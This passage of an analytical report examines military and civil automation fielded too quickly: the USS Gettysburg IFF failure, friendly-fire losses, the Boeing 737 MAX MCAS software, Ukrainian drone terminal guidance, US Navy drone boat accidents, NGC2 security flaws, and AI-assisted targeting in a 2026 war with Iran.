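### Whether the software upgrade was at fault

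Gettysburg was the first cruiser of its class to complete a major modernisation, which included its air defences. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* (2024) quotes a GAO report on the programme from the month of the shootdown. The ship finished the work in February 2023, but in January 2024 inspectors found that several parts of its weapons systems were broken or working poorly. The Navy fixed some of the problems, and in June the crew intercepted a target using the updated combat software. The ship deployed three months later.

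The June test showed that the ship could hit a target, but not that its crew could recognise friendly jets returning during an attack when some IFF data was missing.

The most specific criticism of the software comes from Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO blog article from early 2025, he wrote that the Navy had "rushed" the program that handled the ship's IFF and had not told the crew about serious faults in it. He said three kinds of message tended to get stuck in the software: encrypted IFF replies, the position reports that aircraft send over Link 16, and identifications from the operators who analyse radar emissions. According to Eyer, one of those operators had recognised the jet from its radar, but the report, which the operator sent by pressing a button, got stuck.

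Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote about ten months before the Navy released its findings. The investigators also described missing encrypted IFF replies and a problem with the Link 16 position reports, which supports him on two of the three message types. This makes the rest of his account more credible but does not confirm it. In the passages quoted by TWZ, Air Force Times and Business Insider, the investigators do not blame the upgrade or say that anyone rushed it.

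A Navy officer who briefed reporters said the IFF fault "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". If ships without Gettysburg's new equipment had the same fault, that equipment cannot be the whole explanation. An upgrade could still have introduced the fault, because other ships might have received the same faulty code.

Another officer said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown fixing deficiencies in Aegis. Business Insider values the lost jet at roughly $60 million, more than the Navy spent on these fixes across the fleet. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

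The officers praised contractors for correcting software quickly during the Red Sea campaign. This supports part of the case for speed, because combat involving more than 30 warships had exposed faults that earlier testing had missed or left unfixed. But quick repairs help only when users report faults and engineers fix them before someone fires. On Gettysburg, operators had seen the IFF fail repeatedly during the deployment, but the people who took over that night did not know about the failures. In that sense the Navy fielded the upgraded system prematurely, whether or not it rushed the software.

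Eyer says the Navy would once have failed Gettysburg for its performance in training, but certified the ship anyway because it had too few cruisers and carriers to meet demand. If he is right, the Navy hurried Gettysburg into service because it lacked a replacement, not because it was trying to adopt new technology faster.

### How the crew relied on the machine

Hodges decided to fire, and none of the published findings suggests that Aegis launched the missiles on its own. The automation contributed through the information it gave him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology and cited an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. This is automation bias, though the crew trusted an absence of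 information instead of a label. They took the lack of a friendly reply as meaningful because they assumed the system would have shown them one.

Eyer describes an automatic safeguard that should have stopped the launches. Before each launch, the ship sends an encrypted IFF signal to the target, and the missile system will not fire at anything that replies correctly. If the software loses the reply, the safeguard does nothing, and the crew may be less careful because they assume it is working. Better automation would therefore have been one of the surest ways to protect the jets.

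In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea also fired at a friendly aircraft, an American MQ-9 drone that its crew had misidentified. Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

### The three F-15Es lost over Kuwait

Two incidents in 2026 are useful comparisons because people in aircraft may have fired the shots. In the first, three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait on the third day of the US-Israeli war with Iran. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gives the time as 23:03 Eastern time on 1 March (07:03 on 2 March in Kuwait). All six crew members survived.

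CENTCOM said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake and that it was investigating the cause. Air defences can include fighters, though many people took the statement to mean a missile battery. On 3 March, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the incident, who said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. A former US fighter pilot thought the crews' survival supported this theory because it suggested that small heat-seeking missiles had hit the jets from behind. Video of one falling jet appeared to show its tail fins missing.

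This account is preliminary, comes from unnamed sources, and doesn't explain why a pilot would have fired. The former pilot said a fighter crew should check IFF first and, if there is no friendly reply, go and look. He found it hard to see how anyone could mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft. But Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

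Some commentators drew conclusions about AI before they knew what had happened. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), published on 5 March, linked the losses to the dispute between Hegseth and Anthropic. It said a Patriot missile was generally suspected, but mentioned the reports about a Kuwaiti fighter and said people might never know whether software or human error was responsible. An event is not evidence about AI if it would count as a warning about AI whichever of these was the cause.

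### The F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz

In the second incident, on 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz and its pilot ejected safely. Two days later, CENTCOM said its preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Iran had been launching drones and missiles at ships and American forces in the area.

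CENTCOM did not say what type of aircraft was responsible or whether it had a pilot. Iran's armed forces said it was another F-16, while an Iranian news agency gave a different account. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports that a US official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet, but *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) notes that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. Until investigators answer these questions, nobody can confidently count the F-16 crash as a case of one pilot shooting down another.

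(Abraham also reports that the Pentagon is replacing the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".)

### Friendly fire without automated weapons

An older case is firmer evidence that pilots make this mistake. In April 1994, American fighter pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had flown close enough to look at the helicopters but mistook them for Iraqi ones. Abraham cites a GAO review that described failures of command, communication, coordination and identification. These failures closely resemble the findings on Gettysburg, although no automated weapon chose the helicopters as targets.

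Gunners made the same mistake on a much larger scale before anyone had automated air defence. *Friend or Foe* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1989) describes how Allied gunners off Sicily in 1943 fired on 144 American transport planes carrying 2,000 paratroopers. They destroyed 23, or 16 per cent, and badly damaged 37 more. The gunners were recovering from an enemy raid and mistook the transports for another wave of bombers, even though commanders had made serious efforts to prevent this.

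Friendly fire therefore does not require automation. That leaves open whether automation makes it more or less common.

### Whether automation raises or lowers the rate

The friendly-fire rates from Sicily and 2003 can't be compared directly because the planes faced different risks. Sicily's gunners shot down about one friendly plane in six during a single night, when transports flew low over thousands of guns just after a raid. Patriot crews in 2003 shot down two friendly jets during some 41,000 sorties, but most of the jets never came close to a Patriot crew that was about to fire.

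Counting shots is also misleading. The two missiles Gettysburg fired at friendly jets were about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 400 munitions that American warships fired in the Red Sea campaign, whereas 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in 2003 were against friendly aircraft. But crews often fire several munitions in one engagement, and the ships faced far more real threats than Patriot did. Both differences lower the Navy's percentage.

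A fair test would give crews the same mixture of friendly and hostile aircraft with and without the automation, and record how often they fired on friendly aircraft and how often they failed to fire on hostile ones. Counting only friendly losses would favour a defence that never fires. The test would also need to include broken IFF and lost data links, because automation that normally helps may do harm when part of the system fails without warning.

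If the preliminary accounts of the Iran war are right, friendly aircraft shot down all four American fighters known to have been lost to friendly fire. Ground-based batteries shot down none of them, although they intercepted thousands of missiles and drones. This is evidence against a simple claim that more automated weapons cause more friendly fire, but it does not show that automation made the batteries safer. Patriot crews now use automatic mode mostly against ballistic missiles, while fighter pilots hunting drones have to search the same airspace their allies are using. Fighter pilots also depend on radar, IFF and data links, so this is only a rough comparison between automated and unautomated weapons.

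## The Boeing 737 MAX and its automatic trim software

Armed forces seldom publish enough about an accident to show how a flawed system reached its users. Civil aviation publishes much more, and the Boeing 737 MAX is one of its best-documented cases of flawed automation. In October 2018 and March 2019, software on two new MAX airliners repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing had developed the MAX in a race with its European rival Airbus, so the case also helps measure what flawed automation can cost a company in such a race.

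The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and it reads like a prosecution, but its most important evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test notes.

### The race with Airbus

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 per cent. The following month, the head of Boeing's airliner division told staff that he did not expect Boeing to respond by putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. He preferred to build a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade.

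American Airlines changed that plan. It had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but in spring 2011 its chief executive reportedly told Boeing's chief executive that American was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. Boeing then offered a 737 with new engines. In July, American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and committed to 200 from Boeing, half of them 737s with the new engines. The analyst Richard Aboulafia estimated that putting new engines on the 737 would cost Boeing about $3 billion, and that developing a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion.

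Boeing also promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a computer course, without simulator training. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so an FAA requirement could cost Boeing $391 million or more.

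This promise affected the design. In 2013, managers rejected a computed airspeed reading that pilots could have checked against the sensors, partly because of its cost and the chance that it would lead to simulator training. In 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote that the company would go "face to face with any regulator" who tried to require such training.

Boeing's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and the company cut 2,000 hours from one electronics testing programme. But certification still took more than five years, from Boeing's application to the FAA in January 2012 to March 2017. Boeing employees raised the software's two central faults at least eight months before certification, so the company had time to fix them.

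### What the software was for

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Engine thrust could then push the nose further up towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre that the FAA requires, pilots also felt the control column slacken when its resistance should have changed smoothly.

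Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated too high an angle of attack, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small movable wing at the tail. It did this without the pilots' approval, like a weapon in automatic mode.

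Boeing told the FAA that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". If so, most airline crews would never need it, and its main danger was activating by mistake.

### How one sensor could trigger it

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. In December 2015, a Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA asked whether this left the aircraft "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures", but Boeing kept the design.

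The same reasoning that applies to firing a missile shows why relying on one sensor was a poor choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aircraft reaches a dangerous angle on one flight in 100,000 and that each sensor falsely reports one equally often. A high reading from one sensor is then correct only half the time. If MCAS acts only when both sensors agree, it activates falsely only when both fail on the same flight. If the failures are independent, that happens once in ten billion flights, and a high reading from both sensors is correct about 99.999 per cent of the time.

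A false activation could crash the aircraft, while a missed one would usually leave the pilots with a control column that felt wrong or a stall they had trained to handle. If a false activation is 1,000 times as harmful as a missed one, MCAS should act only when the danger is more than 99.9 per cent likely to be real. In this example, a system using two sensors meets that standard, but a system using one falls far short.

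### More power, repeated activation and no mention in the manual

On 30 March 2016, the MAX's senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at lower speeds and move the stabiliser further at those speeds. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, later told the committee's staff that when he approved the change he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

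Repeated activation made a single bad sensor much more dangerous. After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser ten units nose-down and the pilot takes back eight before the next one. After five activations, the stabiliser is ten units out of position, as far as one uncorrected activation would move it. A safety analysis of only one activation would not reveal this build-up.

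Pilots did not know they might have to counteract MCAS. About three hours after managers approved the redesign, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the crew's operating manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Forkner did, so the timing does not prove deception. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, later said the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft, not to teach them "the system details".

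An alert that the plane's two sensors disagreed might have helped the pilots. Boeing intended every MAX to have one, but a software mistake disabled it on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. Meanwhile, it gave Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, a manual that described the alert as if it worked. The FAA later said that safety rules did not require the alert, but that Boeing had to make it work once it was part of the approved design.

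### The four-second assumption

FAA guidance assumed that a pilot would respond to an unwanted movement of this kind within four seconds. In a simulator session in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's engineers recorded this slow response in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, along with a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or airlines about the slow response, and the rules did not require it to.

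One slow response does not show how often airline pilots would be slow. But if the typical time is four seconds, some pilots take longer, and those pilots also need to be able to survive a fault that can destroy an aircraft. Test pilots assessing MCAS also had an advantage over airline crews, who had never heard of it and would face several other alarms at once.

### What the regulator knew

In 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabiliser. The Indonesian investigators later pointed out that crews who did not know about MCAS could have mistaken it for the speed trim system, although MCAS moved the stabiliser faster.

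Boeing disputes the charge of concealment. In a letter to the committee in September 2020, it said its staff had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name and described it as new. The committee's staff accept that Boeing gave the FAA some of this information.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) makes a more precise criticism. The review's international panel consisted of experts from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities (listed in Bellamy 2019). In passages quoted by the committee, the panel found that Boeing had given separate groups fragments of information about MCAS, so nobody at the FAA could easily see what the whole system did. The panel also thought Boeing should have presented MCAS as new, because it differed in important ways from an earlier version on a military tanker. Patriot's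 designers had similarly borrowed its automatic mode from a weapon with a different purpose.

The FAA had also handed much of the checking to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to the company, and the next month it delegated approval of the safety analysis that covered MCAS. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), a review panel found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did this work.

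The FAA's first detailed review of MCAS, drafted after the first crash, found no breach of the agency's rules. That finding is stronger evidence that Boeing complied with the rules than that the rules were adequate. In a later review, the FAA listed reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had used the switches.

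The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft, operating as Flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times in 13 minutes before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

The safe flight shows that a crew could survive the fault, but that crew needed the help of an extra person with nothing else to do. The crew of Flight 610 had no such person and had not been warned about what happened the previous night. The people who took over USS Gettysburg's combat information centre in 2024 also did not know that its IFF was failing.

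Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions about a week after the crash but did not mention MCAS by name. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after they asked. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, saying it lacked the data to justify a grounding.

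On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and Flight 302 crashed after six minutes, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### How much the pilots and airlines contributed

Indonesia's final report lists nine contributing factors. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarises the report as concluding that Boeing set off the chain of events but that the disaster would not have happened without the other failures. According to Euronews (2019), those failures included poor maintenance and inadequate training.

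Investigators disagreed more sharply about the Ethiopian crash. Flightradar24 reports that Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, names MCAS as the only probable cause. The NTSB (2022), the US accident investigator, published its own comments after Ethiopia left them out of the report. The French investigators did the same. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* quotes their view that "the crew's inadequate actions" contributed, especially before MCAS first activated. Both agencies suggested that the airline had not properly trained its pilots in the procedure Boeing issued after the Lion Air crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* accepts that design and certification mistakes created the conditions for the crash, but criticises Ethiopia for leaving out the pilots' performance.

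The criticism is reasonable. Ethiopia's government owns the airline it was investigating, so it had a reason to prefer an explanation that blamed only Boeing. But the pilots' mistakes do not rule out the software as a cause. Without MCAS, the same crews with the same faulty sensors would still have faced confusing alarms, but the aircraft would not have repeatedly forced its own nose down. MCAS was also the common element in the two crashes, which involved different airlines on different continents.

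Boeing's repairs addressed the same faults. The company said MCAS would now activate only if both sensors agreed, act only once for each false reading, and never move the stabiliser further than pilots could overcome with the control column. In January 2020, Boeing also recommended simulator training for MAX pilots, after spending years trying to avoid such a requirement.

### What the failure cost Boeing

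The grounding lasted 20 months. By January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the crisis at nearly $19 billion. That is more than two and a half times the $7 billion it saved, on Aboulafia's estimates, by not building a new aircraft, and almost 50 times the largest discount it might have owed Southwest for simulator training.

These sums do not show that Boeing was wrong to race Airbus. When the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing had more than 3,600 orders for it, and the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated a profit of $12 million to $15 million on each delivery. Delivering all of them at that profit would earn Boeing $43 billion to $54 billion, well over twice the cost of the crisis by January 2020. A new aircraft would have arrived years later, and Airbus could have taken many of those customers. Boeing's expensive mistakes were its shortcuts in MCAS and in training, and it could have entered the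 race with software that compared two sensors.

Boeing's share price helps to separate the effects of the 737 MAX crisis from those of the pandemic. It was $383 shortly before the first crash and $440 just before the second. By December 2019 it had fallen by about a fifth, to $355. By May 2020, after the pandemic had sharply reduced air travel, it was $133.

Deliveries show a larger early loss. The table uses the two companies' own annual counts, which cover all their airliners.

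| Year | Boeing | Airbus | Boeing's share | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50% | First crash in October |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 31% | MAX grounded from March |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | 22% | Pandemic, with the MAX grounded until November |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 31% | A panel blows off a MAX in flight, then a strike |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 43% | Production recovers |

The 2019 figures are the clearest measure of the grounding's effect, because the pandemic had not yet disrupted air travel. In 2020, Airbus's deliveries fell by 34 per cent. If Boeing's had fallen by the same proportion from their 2018 level, it would have delivered about 530 aircraft, over 370 more than it did. The grounding probably explains most of that gap, although Boeing also held back some 787s, a larger model, for quality checks. Many of the missing MAX deliveries were only delayed, because airlines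 took the aircraft after the grounding ended.

The poor result in 2024 had a different immediate cause. In January that year, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX because workers had not refitted its bolts. The FAA then limited MAX production, and a strike later stopped the main factories. None of this involved MCAS, but production pressure may have contributed to both crises. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the MAX factory, had warned that schedule pressure was damaging quality and said he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft.

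Boeing entered 2026 behind Airbus on deliveries, but it had won more net orders in 2025. Airlines had few alternatives, because only Airbus offered a comparable range of large airliners and it already had years of orders to fill. A company with more rivals might not have recovered as well.

### Where the comparison with weapons holds

Boeing, like the Army with Patriot, counted on people to catch the software's mistakes. It assumed pilots would quickly correct an unwanted activation, and kept that assumption after its own test pilot had failed to do so. In both cases, the people meant to catch the mistakes knew too little about how the software could fail.

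The MAX also added a new function, MCAS, to a familiar aircraft. Boeing had delivered more than 9,000 earlier 737s, and their long record made it easier to treat MCAS as a small addition. Boeing fielded MCAS prematurely by the definition that applies to weapons, because some of its engineers had identified the dangerous faults but nobody had fixed them or told the pilots about them.

But an airline can wait more safely than an army under missile attack. If the FAA had grounded the MAX after the Lion Air crash, airlines would have cancelled flights or used older aircraft. That would have been expensive, since Southwest reportedly lost $67,000 a day on each of its 34 MAXs after the eventual grounding. A commander who switches off a missile battery may leave soldiers exposed to the next salvo. If Boeing moved slowly, it could lose customers to Airbus, whereas an army faces an enemy that may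 kill its soldiers and try to deceive its sensors.

Outsiders also had more power to make Boeing change than soldiers usually have over a weapon's supplier. Regulators grounded the whole fleet, investigators recovered flight data, and Congress obtained about 600,000 pages of records. Airlines could demand compensation or buy from Airbus, whereas a Patriot crew cannot choose another supplier during a war.

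These protections came too late for the passengers on Flight 302. In December 2018, the FAA had an estimate of 15 further crashes and the authority to ground the aircraft, but it let the aircraft keep flying until another one crashed three months later. A military has fewer outside checks than Boeing had, so it could take longer to find and fix a similar fault, and it may have much stronger reasons to keep a flawed system running.

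## Drones and AI models fielded quickly since 2022

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine has had a stronger reason than almost any other country to field new weapons fast. Its small attack drones are the strongest argument for speed, because soldiers see within minutes whether a drone has worked and lose little when it fails. The United States has tried to move as quickly with drone boats, a battlefield network and software that helps choose targets. Faults in these systems can be harder to notice, and some of their errors do far more harm.

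### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The most common strike drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with an explosive charge and a camera. Its pilot steers by live video. If Russian jamming breaks the radio link, the pilot loses control, often just before impact.

Terminal guidance is meant to cover that gap. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the video, and the software then tracks it and steers the drone into it, even if the link is lost. Litnarovych (2026) puts this phase at the last several hundred metres of the flight. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves (CSIS calls fewer systems "autonomous" than many manufacturers do). A person still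 chooses what to attack, but may be unable to call off the attack once the link is lost.

Most attacks without guidance fail. A Ukrainian official cited by The Christian Science Monitor said in July 2024 that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent. The official mainly blamed jamming. Jakub Jajcay, a volunteer who served in a drone unit in Ukraine, wrote in *War on the Rocks* in 2025 that 43 per cent of his unit's sorties hit the intended target, or 20 to 30 per cent if he counted the missions it had to turn down because of weather, faults or interference.

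The evidence for guided drones is weaker. The same official predicted a hit rate of around 80 per cent with AI, and people have since repeated that forecast as if it were a result. Accounts of Bumblebee, an AI-guided quadcopter from a company backed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, give a direct-hit rate above 70 per cent but don't specify which flights count as attempts. None of these figures comes from a fair trial, in which the same pilots would attack similar targets under similar jamming with the guidance on and off.

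Pilots' reports still suggest that AI guidance helps. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Reuters, 2025) quotes one pilot on a 20-kilometre strike against what looked like a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." If pilots save guided drones for difficult shots like this one, a simple comparison of hit rates will understate how much the guidance helps.

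In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War said in the title of its survey of Russian and Ukrainian efforts that the battlefield AI revolution was "not here yet". The newsletter Trench Art now argues that terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay. The two judgements differ partly because they date from different times. Trench Art dates large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range "middle strike" drones.

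According to United24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, the developers of one popular guidance module, TFL-1, worked on it for almost two years. Changes came faster once soldiers had it, since an update takes minutes to install. Another Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, was on the fifth generation of its guidance software by summer 2025 and had extended its drone lock-on range to 2,000 metres.

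### What a failed drone costs

A drone with TFL-1 costs $448, which United24 Media calls only slightly more than an ordinary one. The average cost of a hit is the price divided by the hit rate. The table uses an assumed price of $400 for an ordinary drone. The two unguided hit rates come from the official's ranges, and the 80 per cent rate is the official's forecast.

| Drone and pilot | Hit rate | Drones used per hit | Cost per hit |
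|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drone, new pilot | 10% | 10 | $4,000 |
| Ordinary drone, typical unit | 40% | 2.5 | $1,000 |
| Guided drone, small improvement | 45% | 2.2 | $996 |
| Guided drone, as forecast | 80% | 1.25 | $560 |

On these assumptions, guidance pays for itself if it raises a typical unit's hit rate from 40 to 45 per cent. An army can therefore profit from guidance software that fails more than half the time. (A miss also costs the pilot time and gives the target a chance to escape, which strengthens the case for guidance.)

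The direction of the attack matters as much as the price. An FPV drone usually flies away from its own side, towards a target that a person has picked, so one that loses its target tends to crash near the enemy. Patriot's interceptors, by contrast, flew through airspace full of friendly jets. The drone also has no crew to protect. Brookings quotes Larry Lewis, a defence researcher, who recommends "tactical patience", meaning that an uncrewed system can move closer to check a target because its owner can accept losing it. A Patriot crew that thinks a missile is coming at them cannot do this.

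This tolerance shrinks as the software takes over more of the flight. At an assumed 25 metres a second, a drone covers its last 300 metres in 12 seconds and its last 2,000 metres in 80 seconds. In 80 seconds, a truck marked as the target can pass behind a bus, and the software may follow the wrong vehicle. The argument also fails where civilians or friendly soldiers are close to the target.

Ukraine's experience supports learning about new systems by using them, though conditions there suit this approach unusually well. It is weaker evidence that fielding systems quickly brings a lasting lead. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian developers tested their own target-homing drone, Tyuvik, in June 2024 and announced serial production in May 2025.

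### Drone boats in US Navy tests

The Pentagon launched Replicator, a $1 billion programme, in August 2023 to acquire thousands of drones within two years. It wanted enough air and sea drones to hinder a Chinese move across the Taiwan Strait, and was encouraged by Ukraine's success against Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

Two boats collided off California in July 2025 while the Navy was testing some of its most advanced drone boats, Reuters reported that August. One boat had stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, the other ran into its side, jumped over its deck and landed in the water beyond. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes it as the first high-profile accident of its kind. Weeks earlier, another drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized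 and threw its captain into the sea, but rescuers pulled him out and he declined medical care.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and the two boat makers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment on the accidents. The Pentagon called its tests part of a "competitive and iterative approach", but it paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety.

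The accidents are poor evidence against fast adoption, since a test range is the right place for a boat to fail. It is more worrying that the Navy was buying the boats while still testing them. It had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was already building dozens of boats a month. If a test exposes a fault that needs new hardware, the Navy has to alter every boat it has accepted.

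The comparison with Ukraine was also inexact from the start. Reuters notes that Ukraine's sea drones are mostly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each. The US Navy wanted boats that could move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each. That was a harder task, and nobody had yet shown that it could be done in combat.

### A warning about the Army's new network

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to give soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders the same live data. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. Anduril said a version was working in a field test eight weeks later. In a live-fire exercise, soldiers using the new software fired 26 howitzer missions. Anduril reported that they fired within seconds, while crews on the old system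 struggled with delays.

On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the NGC2 battlefield communication prototype, wrote in a memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) quotes the memo: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. One outside application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 that the Army still needed to assess. Chiulli attributed the problems to what seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2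 prototype*.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot". Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which does not contradict the findings about other companies' applications. Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a process for finding and fixing such problems. In a later version of the story, carried by The Sunday Guardian, the Army said it had fixed many of the flaws within days or weeks, with one application outstanding.

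The officials' reply is good because the Army found the flaws in a prototype, before any enemy is known to have used them, and repaired many of them quickly. In June 2026 it chose Anduril's Lattice software as the base for expanding NGC2 across the force (DefenseScoop, 2026). Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes security teams that now scan new software continuously, as the Army adds it and while soldiers use it.

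But users had not found these flaws. A gunner notices when a howitzer mission is slow but would have no reason to notice that a stranger can read the data. The howitzer trial went well at about the time Chiulli wrote the memo. Soldiers' feedback improved Ukraine's drones, but in this case soldiers would have reported a success. The Army learned of the danger because an official with authority to object looked for it.

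### Fewer independent testers

The Pentagon has since had fewer such people. DOT&E, the testing office that repeatedly criticised Patriot's training, checks weapons independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

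The services still run their own trials, and DOT&E could not always make them listen. For example, it waited a long time for a Patriot test against a mock anti-radiation missile. The boat accidents happened too soon after the order to be blamed on it. The cut will probably cause harm later, and that harm will be hard to see because the office mainly reported problems that the buyers had little incentive to publish. *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* (Abou-Elias and Hartung, 2026) makes a related complaint that the January 2026 AI memorandum measures adoption and neglects reliability.

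### What AI did in the Iran war

American forces relied heavily on AI to choose targets when the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. Their main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System. It developed from Project Maven, which Google worked on until 2018, when employees objected to helping the Pentagon.

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described Maven's work in March. He said it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. He said it also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed routes and munitions.

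Anthropic's Claude was one component of Maven, and accounts of its role differ. Air Force Times reported that it ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets. Both can be true, since a model can rank targets it did not create. The Decoder, however, reported that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One (2026) warned against thinking of the whole system as "Claude-based".

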